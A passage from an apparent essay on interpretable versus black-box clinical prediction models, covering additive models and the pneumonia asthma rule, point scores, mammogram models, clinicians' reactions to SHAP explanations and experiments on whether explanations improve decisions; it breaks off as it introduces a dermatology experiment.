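Here β₀ is a baseline, fⱼ is the curve for input xⱼ, and fᵢⱼ is a surface for one pair of inputs, which a reader can view as a coloured grid. The function g converts the risk to log odds, the natural logarithm of the risk divided by one minus the risk. The software fits the single curves first, then uses the remaining errors to find pairs that improve the predictions.

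In their model of the risk of dying from pneumonia, the baseline is about −2.2, or a risk of 10%. Being 86 adds 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5 °C adds about 1. If everything else contributes zero, an 86-year-old with that fever has a total of −0.85, or a risk of 30%. Without the fever, the total is −1.85 and the risk is 14%. A Shapley value can't be used this way, for the reasons given earlier.

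The pairs capture some interactions, such as the one between age and cancer. The predicted risk rises with age among patients without cancer, as expected, but among those with cancer it is highest for the youngest, perhaps because childhood cancers differ from adult ones. The software kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs.

*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on larger combinations of variables, but remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets.

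### The asthma rule

The pneumonia model's history began in the mid-1990s, when a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, reaching an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

The project also tested a system that learned readable rules, including the asthma pattern from the first section. Asthma appeared to lower the risk of dying only because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care.

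The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment and appeared to be at lower risk than they were. So the team chose logistic regression and accepted the lower accuracy. That model had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but anyone could see the negative weight and change it.

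About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 9,847 patients from the same project and tested it on another 4,352. The asthma pattern reappeared as a term that lowered the risk score. An expert can delete that term or redraw it to raise the score. The model doesn't need retraining afterwards, so related inputs such as wheezing don't take over the term's role, whereas they might in a neural network retrained without the asthma input.

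The other curves revealed more problems. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, probably for the same reason, and the researchers on the original project had not noticed either effect. The heart rate curve had an odd shape because 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero, meaning that staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal.

The additive model was at least as accurate as the black-box models tested alongside it. A second additive model, built to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, used 3,956 inputs and was trained on almost 200,000 patients.

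| Model | AUROC, death from pneumonia | AUROC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive, single inputs only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive, with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost, a boosting method | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The table leaves out neural networks, which outperformed logistic regression by about 0.02 on these pneumonia patients in the 1990s. Their score would therefore be about the same as the additive model's.

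Correcting the dangerous asthma term also does not raise a model's AUROC, and may lower it. The test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients, so those with asthma had also received intensive care and survived more often. The data also do not show how much risk to assign instead, since hardly any of the patients with asthma went untreated, so a doctor has to supply that number.

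The readmission model is harder to call interpretable, because it has more than 4,000 terms. For a patient with a predicted risk of 93%, Caruana and colleagues show the six largest terms, four of which are overlapping counts of earlier hospital stays. The six add up to about 1.5, less than a third of what it takes to raise the baseline to 93%. Each number is exact, unlike LIME's, but a doctor who reads only these six sees only part of the explanation.

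### Point scores fitted to data

Doctors have designed hundreds of point scores, often by choosing a few inputs and adjusting the points by hand. Software can now search for the best score directly. In the simplest version that Rudin describes, it minimises the share of patients the score misclassifies plus a penalty, λ, for each item. If λ is 0.01, a five-item score that misclassifies 18% of patients has a total of 0.18 + 0.05 = 0.23, while a nine-item score that misclassifies 16% has a total of 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, so the software selects the five-item score.

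RiskSLIM, a program that Rudin helped develop, replaces the error rate with the loss function of logistic regression, which also penalises poor probabilities:

(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ Σⱼ bⱼxᵢⱼ)) + λ × (number of non-zero bⱼ)

Here n is the number of patients, yᵢ is 1 if patient i had the outcome and −1 if not, xᵢⱼ is the patient's value for item j, and bⱼ is the number of points for that item. Each bⱼ must be a whole number from −10 to 10. With 20 candidate items, there are 21^20 possible scores, or about 3 × 10^26, so the program needs mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of them. Rounding the weights from an ordinary logistic regression is much easier but can produce large errors. For example, if three findings each have a weight of 0.4, all three weights round to zero, although together the findings add 1.2 to the log odds.

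A good short score can compete with complex models on accuracy. Cinà and colleagues cite a stroke model that matched the most accurate machine learning methods and was as easy to read as the scores doctors already used. Short scores also leave less room for clerical errors. If staff make a mistake on 1% of the items they enter by hand, a form with 130 items has a 73% chance of containing at least one error, compared with 5% for a form with five.

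Point scores lose accuracy because they are coarse. The sepsis score in the first section gave 3 points for any lactate above 2, so a value of 2.1 added as much to the score as 9. An additive model would use a curve instead of a cutoff.

### Named findings and prototypes

Points and curves don't work for pixels, because a single pixel has no medical meaning. A concept bottleneck model works in two stages instead. An image network first scores a fixed list of named findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. A second, simpler model then computes the diagnosis from those scores alone. A radiologist can correct a finding she disagrees with and see how the diagnosis changes, which she can't do with a heat map.

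However, the scores can carry information about things other than the findings they are named after, a problem researchers call leakage. Suppose the diagnosis depends on five findings. If the first stage reports each one as yes or no, the second stage can distinguish only 32 kinds of patient, but probabilities can pass on far more information. For two patients with equally large hearts, the network might score "enlarged heart" as 0.80 when the X-ray came from a portable machine and 0.70 when it didn't, and the second stage could use the difference to predict pneumonia. The radiologist would think the network was just a little more certain about the first patient's heart.

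Training both stages together encourages leakage, because the software then adjusts the finding scores to improve the diagnosis. Training them separately prevents that adjustment, though a score can still reflect other things in the image. Rounding the scores to yes or no blocks most of the leakage, but then the model can't use evidence missing from the list. Developers can lengthen the list if radiologists are willing to label every new finding on the training images. Even with a longer list, the first stage is a black box, because nobody can follow how it recognised the fluid.

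Prototype models compare parts of a new image with parts of training images. Rudin's example is a network that identifies a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble stored examples. The prediction is a weighted sum of the similarities, so the displayed comparisons are part of the calculation. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as the black-box models they are based on, but harder to train. The network learns its own measure of similarity, so a radiologist shown two patches of lung would still have to guess whether the network matched them because of the disease or the scanner.

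### Tables of clinical data

The best-known test of the trade-off is a 2019 review by Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*. They checked 282 comparisons between logistic regression and machine learning in recent clinical studies for five sources of bias, such as giving the two methods different inputs. In the 145 comparisons at low risk of bias, the two methods performed equally well on average. In the other 137, machine learning performed better, by a margin equivalent to raising an AUROC from 0.80 to about 0.85.

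The confidence interval for the fair comparisons is wide enough to allow an average advantage of about 0.03 in either direction, again starting from 0.80. The review excluded images and other data with very large numbers of inputs. The median study had 1,250 patients and 19 inputs, and 22 of the 26 studies with neural networks used only one hidden layer, so the review didn't test modern deep learning.

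More recent studies of similar data have mostly found small differences in accuracy. *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026) predicted deaths in 2,353 intensive care stays. XGBoost, a boosted-tree program, had an AUROC of 0.855 and logistic regression had 0.823, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. Logistic regression was slightly ahead on a measure that gives more weight to the rare deaths. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* reviewed models that predict when removing a clot will fail to help a stroke patient. The mean AUROC was 0.83 for regression (range 0.78 to 0.87) and 0.81 for machine learning (range 0.65 to 0.98). In *Machine learning models for predicting metabolic syndrome to support clinical decision-making*, a study of adults with HIV, logistic regression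 narrowly came first among the main models.

*Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the data. Clinical tables tend to be small and noisy, with a few inputs that doctors chose because they already knew those inputs mattered. Flexible models need more data to become stable. In one study the paper cites, a random forest could need over 20 times as many events per input as logistic regression.

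Tabular foundation models may weaken that explanation. These networks are trained in advance, so they can make predictions from a new table without tuning, and they do well on small samples. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) reports that in early clinical studies, one such model, TabPFN, ranked patients as well as or better than logistic regression and boosted trees. Its probabilities were accurate in some settings but less so when the outcome was rare. For now, a hospital with a table of 20 familiar inputs probably loses little accuracy by choosing a model its staff can read, but it should test both kinds of model.

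### Whole health records

Choosing an understandable model can reduce accuracy more when the input is a patient's entire record, with thousands of codes spread over years. *CEHR-XGPT* (2025) reports AUROCs on the public benchmark EHRSHOT for simpler methods and for CLMBR, a foundation model for health records.

| Task | CLMBR | Boosted trees | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient outcomes, average | 0.824 | 0.774 | 0.719 |
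| Admission to intensive care | 0.848 | 0.799 | 0.701 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.810 | 0.741 | 0.751 |
| New diagnoses, average | 0.707 | 0.719 | 0.749 |
| New pancreatic cancer | 0.813 | 0.824 | 0.856 |

Choosing logistic regression would seriously reduce accuracy for outcomes such as admission to intensive care, but it was the best of the three models on average for new diagnoses. Some of these diagnoses are rare, so chance may have affected the results. The comparison also lacked an additive model, although one closed nearly all of the gap between logistic regression and boosting in Caruana and colleagues' readmission data.

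*Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* (2025) found that foundation models predicted cancer three years ahead better than an XGBoost model did one year ahead. But the XGBoost model used only diagnoses, so some of the advantage may have come from richer data. Even where logistic regression performs better, a model with thousands of weights is hard to interpret.

### Mammograms

*AsymMirai* (Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues, 2024), from a team that included Rudin, provides one of the clearest measurements of how much accuracy image models lose when they are built to be understandable. The team studied Mirai, a black-box network that predicts a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years from her mammograms. When they replaced one breast's images with mirror images of the other's, Mirai gave uniformly low risks, even if there was a visible lesion. Mirai's predictions evidently depended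 on differences between the breasts.

AsymMirai is a simpler model than Mirai, built around differences between the left and right breasts. It keeps Mirai's first image layers but replaces the later ones with a direct calculation. For each of the two standard views, it compares the breasts place by place and finds the area where they differ most. The risk score is the average of the largest differences from the two views. A red box shows the radiologist which area produced the score.

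On screening mammograms from Emory University's collection, AsymMirai had an AUROC of 0.79 for predicting cancer within one year, compared with 0.84 for Mirai. At five years, the figures were 0.66 and 0.71, so AsymMirai's advantage over guessing, which has an AUROC of 0.5, was about a quarter smaller than Mirai's. Donnelly and colleagues found the differences statistically significant when they tested them directly, though they describe the performance as similar and point out that the confidence intervals overlap.

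That is a substantial loss for a screening programme. In a separate comparison described in *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening*, Mirai scored 0.67 for five-year risk and the Tyrer-Cuzick model, a standard clinical risk calculator, scored 0.61. The populations differ, but simplifying Mirai could lose much of its advantage over the calculator. But Mirai's accuracy also varies by about as much from place to place. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* found a concordance index, a measure similar to AUROC, of only 0.63 in Mexican women.

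AsymMirai is less accurate than Mirai, but radiologists can recognise some of its mistakes. Donnelly and colleagues show three false alarms in which the red box or the image pointed to a cause, such as a badly positioned breast or an implant missing from one view. Mirai also gave high scores to two of these women, with nothing to warn the radiologist. AsymMirai is still only partly interpretable, because the box shows where the breasts differ but the measure of difference comes from a neural network's internal features.

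Rudin's claim that she has never met a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box depends partly on counting designs like this as interpretable. No image model in this section fully meets the stricter definition used here, which requires that a person can follow the actual calculation. The largest models may have no interpretable version to be compared with. In their 2026 paper, Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, write that many modern models, including language models and other foundation models, have no known interpretable design.

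### Why simple models get passed over

Developers often choose black boxes for short clinical tables, and Rudin thinks belief in the trade-off stops many of them from trying anything else. Her best example is a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. One team instead built an interpretable additive model that was just as accurate, and won a prize. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, says that most people who use machine learning never attempt an interpretable model, but it gives no count.

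Published results would reinforce that belief. A developer who read all 282 of Christodoulou and colleagues' comparisons without checking their quality would conclude that machine learning usually performs better. In *A systematic review of machine learning in heart disease prediction*, Banerjee and Paçal (2025) likewise found that models combining many trees or other predictors dominate on structured data, though most of the evidence came from a few public datasets and the models were seldom tested at other hospitals. In *Stop comparing spells*, Mangalam and Kiyono (2026) blame journals for rewarding novelty and performance over understanding. The biased comparisons fit that account, but carelessness could also explain them.

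The effort of building these models is a better-documented reason. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to keep models short took significantly longer to train. Caruana and colleagues needed two to three days on ten computers for their readmission model. Rudin argues that computing time matters little compared with a harmful error, but expertise is harder to find. Someone has to choose sensible inputs, read the curves and decide what to do about a term like asthma, and she notes that many organisations have nobody trained to do this.

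Rudin also blames profit for the use of opaque models. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, uses more than 130 factors, yet three rules based on age, sex and past offences are about as accurate. A company can hardly charge for three rules that anyone can copy. This explains why companies keep their models secret better than it explains why they make them complex. Rudin points out that COMPAS would apparently be interpretable if its owner published it. The same is true of the first Epic sepsis model.

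## What clinicians ask for and what the methods supply

In interviews, clinicians ask more about whether a model's score makes sense for a particular patient and what they should do next than about how the model computed it. Most explanation methods address only the calculation. A doctor may follow every step of it and still not know what to do for her patient, which may be one reason these methods have helped clinicians so little.

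### The Zurich study

Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians’ needs and developers’ goals*, followed a team at University Hospital Zurich for about a year as it designed a decision support system for neurological intensive care. The patients had bleeding around the brain from a burst aneurysm. Some of them later develop delayed cerebral ischaemia, in which part of the brain gets too little blood. The system estimated the chance of this in the next 48 hours by averaging the predictions of two models. One used facts known at admission, such as age and the severity of the bleed, and the other used blood tests repeated throughout the stay.

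Ninety-five doctors and nurses answered a survey, three clinicians and three developers joined a focus group, and the researchers held 11 interviews. The study's total of 112 participants is the sum of these three groups, so it may include some people more than once. Only four participants were developers: a data scientist, a designer and two software engineers.

At the start, the clinicians' intention to use the system averaged 6.4 on a scale from 1 to 7. The developers then built a prototype that explained the score with Shapley values, which measure each input's contribution to the prediction. A bar chart showed the contributions of the admission data, and a coloured grid showed how each blood test's contribution changed over time.

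Seven clinicians talked aloud while they used the prototype. One senior doctor found the bar chart sensible but did not find the grid useful, saying, "I am not a mathematician." The score had been high on 30 November, and the doctor wanted to know what staff had done that day and whether the patient later developed ischaemia. The doctor also asked whether the risk would fall after a dose of mannitol, a drug that lowers pressure inside the skull.

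Bienefeld and colleagues identified three differences between developers and clinicians from the interviews, one of which was about the purpose of an explanation. The developers thought clinicians had to understand what the model was doing, but the clinicians wanted to know whether the result was clinically plausible. They checked this by opening the patient's ordinary records alongside the tool.

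The developers and clinicians also trusted different evidence. The developers relied on the data, because the model had picked out the factors that best predicted ischaemia. The clinicians treated the score as one piece of evidence among several and gave more weight to examining the patient. A patient's inability to move an arm, for example, may be an important sign of ischaemia, but the system could not take it into account. One junior doctor asked for a box in which to enter such findings.

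Finally, the developers hoped to discover new patterns, while the clinicians trusted patterns that medicine had already established. Doctors accepted the severity of the bleed as a reason for a high score because earlier studies had linked it to ischaemia. But one who saw a high white blood cell count among the reasons wondered whether the correlation was random. Another was reluctant to trust a system that repeatedly highlighted creatinine, a marker of kidney function, without support in the literature. The same doctor added that if the system were right, they would have discovered a new biomarker.

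The doubts about unfamiliar inputs were reasonable, because the developers had trained the models on only 143 patients and let software choose about ten inputs for each model from 60 candidates. With so few patients, some inputs will look predictive by chance. The AUROC was about 0.75 and varied considerably between test samples. A Shapley value can't show whether the association with the white cell count would hold in new patients.

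However, judging a model by its plausibility can waste what it has learned. Bienefeld and colleagues warn of confirmation bias and cite a study of a sepsis system whose alerts were delayed until patients showed symptoms, because clinicians did not trust them earlier. Such a delay removes much of the value of an early warning.

This was one system in one hospital, and seven people are too few to show how common the complaint is. The mannitol question is still a good test, because any doctor might ask it and Shapley values don't provide the information needed to answer it.

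### Would mannitol lower the risk?

The Zurich model had no input for mannitol, but a dose might still have changed the score, because mannitol raises the concentration of dissolved particles in the blood, which was an input. That change would only have reflected how the concentration was associated with ischaemia in earlier patients. If doctors had mostly given mannitol to the sickest of those patients, a high concentration would be linked to bad outcomes, and the score could rise even after a dose that had helped.

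Letting doctors change inputs on the screen would not solve this. Bienefeld and colleagues point out that a clinician could lower the creatinine value, watch the score fall, and wrongly conclude that lowering the patient's creatinine would prevent ischaemia. A counterfactual explanation carries the same risk, since it also describes how the score would change.

*Explainable AI in healthcare: to explain, to predict, or to describe?* (Carriero, de Hond and colleagues, 2025) traces the confusion to the word "explanation". It borrows the statistician Galit Shmueli's distinction between describing patterns in data, predicting outcomes for new patients, and explaining causes. It argues that SHAP and similar methods only describe the patterns a model found in its data.

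To demonstrate this, Carriero and colleagues simulated hospital patients with known causes of kidney disease. They trained a boosted-tree model on 20,000 of them to predict the disease from smoking, high blood pressure, age and insulin prescriptions, then ran SHAP. The model performed well on 100,000 new simulated patients, with an AUROC of 0.80 and accurate probabilities. But the explanation would have misled anyone looking for causes:

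| Input | True role in the simulation | What SHAP showed | Reason for the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin | No effect on kidney disease | Most important input | Diabetes causes both, and the data did not record diabetes |
| Smoking | Causes the disease by raising blood pressure | Least important input | The model already knew the blood pressure |
| Age | Not a protective factor | Older patients had lower predicted risk | Older people are in hospital for many other reasons |

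An example shows how the insulin result arises. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have diabetes, and 100 of those 200 take insulin. Kidney disease develops in 30% of patients with diabetes and 5% of the others, and insulin does not affect the risk. Among the 100 patients on insulin, 30 develop the disease. Among the 900 not on insulin, 70 do, or 7.8%. A model given data on insulin use but not on diabetes will correctly predict 30% for patients on insulin and 7.8% for the rest. For a patient on insulin, it is correct to explain that her score would have been 7.8% without it, which is a counterfactual explanation. But if she stops taking insulin, she still has diabetes and her risk is still 30%.

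Statisticians write these two quantities differently. P(disease | no insulin) is the risk among people who happen not to take insulin, which is 7.8% here. P(disease | do(no insulin)) is the risk if nobody took it, which is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. The risk if everybody took it is also 10%, so insulin has no effect. The model learns the first kind of quantity, but clinicians need the second to decide on treatment.

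Interpretable models have the same limitation, because they also learn associations. *Causality in Explainable AI*, from CHAI, a British research hub on causality in health care, describes how easily clinicians could misread an explanation. If it gives low blood pressure as the main reason for a sepsis alert, they will be tempted to use that to explain what is happening to the patient.

The age result in the simulation is a problem for clinicians who judge a model by its plausibility. A doctor would probably reject a model that rated older patients as safer, even though the pattern was accurate for that hospital's patients and improved the predictions. Clinicians can't tell from the explanation alone whether an odd reason means that the model is broken, as with the asthma rule, or that the patients in its data were unusual.

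Bienefeld and colleagues recommend causal models. Researchers can build a model that estimates the effect of one treatment if they have a trial or good records of who received it and why. Estimating the effect of every input on the screen is much harder. Carriero and colleagues note that the necessary assumptions typically hold for at most one variable in a model. They also note that causal explanation methods need a diagram of how all the variables affect each other, which researchers rarely have.

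### Clinicians who preferred SHAP

Clinicians in a German study liked SHAP much more than the Zurich doctors did. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist about a prototype that uses seven blood values to warn of worsening heart failure. Each participant saw three explanations of the same prediction: a SHAP bar chart, a table of three counterfactuals, and an if-then rule based on two of the values. Twelve of the 15 ranked SHAP first. They could read the bars quickly, and the blood value they expected to matter most contributed the most to the score.

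Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, asked ten doctors in Pavia, Italy, to judge predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed hospital care. The doctors preferred SHAP in 58% of their evaluations. Infectious disease specialists chose it 72% of the time and emergency doctors 44%. The emergency doctors often preferred a small decision tree, which one of them compared to the flowcharts they carry in their heads. The doctors gave the lowest ratings to a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, although it was the only one of the three that was itself an interpretable model. They could in principle follow its calculations but evidently did not find it easy to use, perhaps because they needed more training to read it.

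These results are compatible with the Zurich complaints. The German and Italian doctors were comparing SHAP with alternatives, some harder to read, and they saw a single bar chart instead of a grid that changed over time. The Zurich doctor also accepted the bar chart of familiar admission facts. The unfamiliar blood tests and crowded display may have put the Zurich clinicians off more than the Shapley values themselves. In the German study, two cardiologists had checked in advance that the explanations were clinically plausible, so the interviews could not show how doctors react to implausible ones.

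Some participants read the explanations as treatment advice. One German cardiologist said of SHAP, "I'd factor this into medication dosing," and another thought the counterfactuals showed which treatments to pursue. Colleagues saw the danger in this, and one warned that a counterfactual with higher haemoglobin might prompt someone to give an unnecessary transfusion. The same colleague said that a sodium level of 155 "would be incompatible with life".

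A popular explanation may not protect doctors from bad predictions either. Bergomi and colleagues chose cases so that half the predictions were wrong, but the Pavia doctors agreed with 86% of all the predictions, so they must have accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, and some cases were borderline. The doctors gave their verdict only after seeing all three explanations, so the study can't show whether any of them caused the agreement.

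### Six requests, four kinds of explanation

Across interviews and surveys, clinicians ask for much the same things, and they want them within minutes. They want reasons consistent with medical knowledge and the score interpreted in the context of the patient. They also want evidence that the system works for similar patients, an indication of how uncertain its prediction is, and a suggestion of what to do.

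Reasons that fit existing knowledge are the easiest to provide. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* interviewed nurses and doctors, and seven participants wanted explanations that matched their own way of thinking. A SHAP chart lets doctors quickly compare the model's reasons with their own. But a reason can be too familiar. Ten of the 15 German participants criticised the two-value rule as too simple or obvious, and one said, "I already knew that." A useful explanation therefore has to add something new without seeming so strange that doctors dismiss it, and no method controls how familiar or strange its explanations will seem.

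Context is harder to supply. The German participants asked for normal ranges and trends, because a sharp rise may matter more than a high value. Developers could add both to a SHAP chart without changing the method, but they can't add information the model never received, such as the patient's paralysed arm.

When clinicians want evidence about similar patients, the natural choice is explanation by example, which finds past patients who resemble this one and shows what happened to them. The method needs a lot of data. Suppose the Zurich system picked out the ten most similar of its 143 patients, and six had developed ischaemia. With so few patients, the true rate for such people could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 83%. Widening the search to 50 patients would narrow the range, but 50 is over a third of the dataset, so many of them would not be very similar.

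Explanations can also make predictions seem more certain than they are. Haas and colleagues asked 15 participants what they could learn from each explanation about the reliability of the prediction, and nine answered favourably for SHAP. Yet a SHAP chart contains no information about reliability, because it divides a prediction among the inputs in the same way whether the prediction is right or wrong.

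The request for a suggested action was prominent in 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands, which Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*. The clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and act on it within their existing routines, while the experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance measures. The developers in Zurich had instead concentrated on showing how the model worked, so developers don't all misjudge clinicians in the same way.

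Clinicians have too little time for some of the more informative formats. A doctor in the Zurich focus group needed to see within minutes whether a high score made sense and whether to order an emergency scan. The two Pavia doctors who talked aloud spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and more than 30 on each decision tree. In Germany, seven participants found the counterfactual table too dense or slow to read, and six at first mistook its three separate scenarios for measurements over time.

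| Request | SHAP | Heat map | Similar past patients | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits known medicine | Yes, if the inputs are familiar | Shows only the location | Often, if the cases are recognisable | Sometimes, but may propose impossible values |
| Patient's context | Only the model's inputs | Only the image | More, if it shows full records | Only the model's inputs |
| Accuracy in similar patients | No | No | Yes, with enough patients and known outcomes | No |
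| Uncertainty | No | No | Partly, from the mix of outcomes | Partly, by showing how close the score is to a threshold |
| Suggested action | No | At most, where to look again | What doctors did before, which may not be what works | Seems to, but describes only the score |
| Speed | Seconds | Seconds | Depends on the number of cases | Slower |

SHAP does best on the first request, for plausibility, but a plausible explanation may not be faithful to the model. Two other requests, for accuracy in similar patients and for uncertainty, don't require an explanation of the model. A hospital that collected outcomes could print a line under a black-box model's score, such as "Of the last 200 patients here with a similar score, 90 developed this complication."

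A single design for explanations is unlikely to suit every clinician. One nurse in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* thought a system for assigning beds needed less explanation than one for diagnosing pneumonia, and another thought junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff. Pairs of doctors in Pavia agreed only weakly when they rated the same explanations. Eight of the German participants wanted several kinds of explanation together, and one suggested showing SHAP by default, with counterfactuals available on a click.

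### What clinicians like and what they understand

Most of this evidence consists of opinions from small groups looking at prototypes. Imaging research has the same weakness. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of image models. The median study had ten evaluators, and the reviewers judged about 60% of the studies to be at high risk of bias, partly because they gave that rating to every study with fewer than ten clinicians.

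Explanations mostly received good ratings in studies that measured each quality directly: 25 of 33 reported that they were understandable, 24 of 33 that they increased trust, and 20 of 22 that clinicians found them useful. But only six studies directly tested whether explanations stopped clinicians from accepting wrong advice, and two of those found a benefit.

High ratings may not show that clinicians understood what they saw. In one study that Ud Din and colleagues describe, researchers tested 27 ophthalmologists on six types of explanation, and the doctors often overestimated how much they had understood. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, 22 clinicians diagnosed lung disease with a prototype chatbot. They trusted highlighted text most and most often preferred it, but decision trees took the least mental effort, and the researchers detected no difference in diagnostic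 accuracy between formats.

Preferences may still help show what is wrong with a method. In one study of prostate MRI, ten radiologists rated feature-attribution heat maps poorly, mainly because the maps highlighted the wrong places. In another study, seven radiologists responded well to explanations that used medical concepts. The studies differed in both design and type of explanation, so they are weak evidence that radiologists prefer medical concepts to heat maps. In the largest comparison in the review, with 118 people, counterfactual images did better than LIME and another attribution method. However, the participants were not medical experts and may have wanted different things from an explanation than clinicians do.

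### What patients want

Researchers have asked patients less often than clinicians. Kuo, Freethy and colleagues (2024), in *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, reviewed 44 studies, which covered 689 people in interviews and 402 in focus groups, and found that patients were under-represented. Many participants were also discussing hypothetical systems.

When researchers asked patients about AI, their concerns went beyond how a model reached a particular score. Twenty Dutch patients who came for CT scans wanted proof that the technology worked, information about the procedure, personal contact, and clarity about who was accountable. Fifty Australian women broadly accepted AI in breast screening, as long as it performed well and humans stayed involved. A hospital can meet most of these requests without explaining individual predictions.

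Doctors may also misjudge what patients want. One German cardiologist thought patients had no use for counterfactual figures and only wanted to know whether they would get better or worse. But *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (Bioengineer.org, 2026) reports a comparison based on clinical scenarios in which people standing in for patients were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than physicians were. Both groups valued explanations of causes and mechanisms.

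Satisfaction is a poor reason to give patients counterfactuals from an ordinary prediction model. A patient who reads that her risk would be lower with a different blood value will want to change that value, and she is less likely than a cardiologist to notice when changing it would be useless or dangerous.

### Doctors cannot fully explain themselves either

Defenders of black-box models often reply that medicine already depends on judgements nobody can fully explain. A radiologist may recognise pneumonia at a glance and work out her reasons afterwards, and no one can check those reasons against what happened in her brain. If a hospital accepts her readings because she is usually right, it could accept a model on the same grounds. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2026) similarly argues that trust should rest on rigorous validation and on studies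 of how a model affects medical decisions.

This is a good answer to anyone who demands a complete account of a model's calculation, since no doctor could fully account for her own thinking. Many clinicians don't seem to demand such an account. In one study that Kuo and colleagues reviewed, the 20 doctors and nurses interviewed at an American hospital were generally willing to trust a sepsis system without fully understanding it. The Dutch clinicians largely left questions of trust and accountability to institutions, although they also said they had little support when a system was uncertain or wrong.

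But a colleague who expected ischaemia could have answered the Zurich doctor's question. She could say whether mannitol was likely to help, because she knows what the drug does, and she could change her mind after examining the patient's arm. She could answer even if her stated reasons for expecting ischaemia were not her real ones. Validating the Zurich model on thousands more patients would show how far to trust its score, but the doctor would still need separate evidence, ideally from a trial, to know whether to give the drug.

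## Whether explanations improve clinical decisions

An explanation may improve or worsen clinicians' decisions whether or not they like it, so researchers have to measure its effect by experiment. So far, explanations have made clinicians more accurate in some experiments and made no clear difference in others. In one experiment with lay people, wrong AI advice misled participants more when it came with an explanation.

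### What a fair test needs

Testing whether an explanation helps requires a comparison group that sees the same AI advice without it, but many experiments compare explained advice with no AI at all. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (2026), 20 physicians predicted whether patients' lung cancer would come under control, first on their own and then with a model's prediction and SHAP values. Their accuracy rose from 57% to 65%. The prediction alone might have produced the whole gain, so the result is not evidence that the SHAP values helped.

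The experiment also has to include some wrong AI advice. If the advice is always right, anything that persuades people to follow it will raise their accuracy, and the experiment can't detect harm. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice and acknowledges that wrong advice could have lowered performance.

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) also tested only correct advice. In the experiment, 222 physicians received a suggested diagnosis for each chest X-ray, sometimes with marks showing where the problem was. Emergency and internal medicine physicians performed 5.7% better with the marks. Radiologists performed 3.4% better, which could be due to chance. Physicians could get a perfect score by agreeing with every suggestion,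 so the experiment couldn't show whether the marks would also make wrong advice more convincing.

Researchers should measure accuracy as well as trust. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, define trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, meaning how much the system changes what a person does. A doctor can trust a system and still overrule it, and relying on it more is an improvement only in cases where the system does better than she would. Few studies measure any of this. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (2026) cites a review of 37 studies that applied explainable AI to skin cancer images. Three of the 37 tested how explanations affected people's performance or confidence.

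*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) tested a version of the placebo explanations described earlier. The researchers made them by shuffling the inputs and their contributions, so that the number for one blood test might appear beside another. Experts checked that none of the shuffled explanations happened to fit a rare but plausible patient. The doctors did not know the explanations had been shuffled. Ten cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but a larger trial could use the same method.

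### Lay people and doctors judging skin images

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, ran two experiments that included wrong advice and a group with no explanation. In the first, 623 people without medical training each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of the 12.

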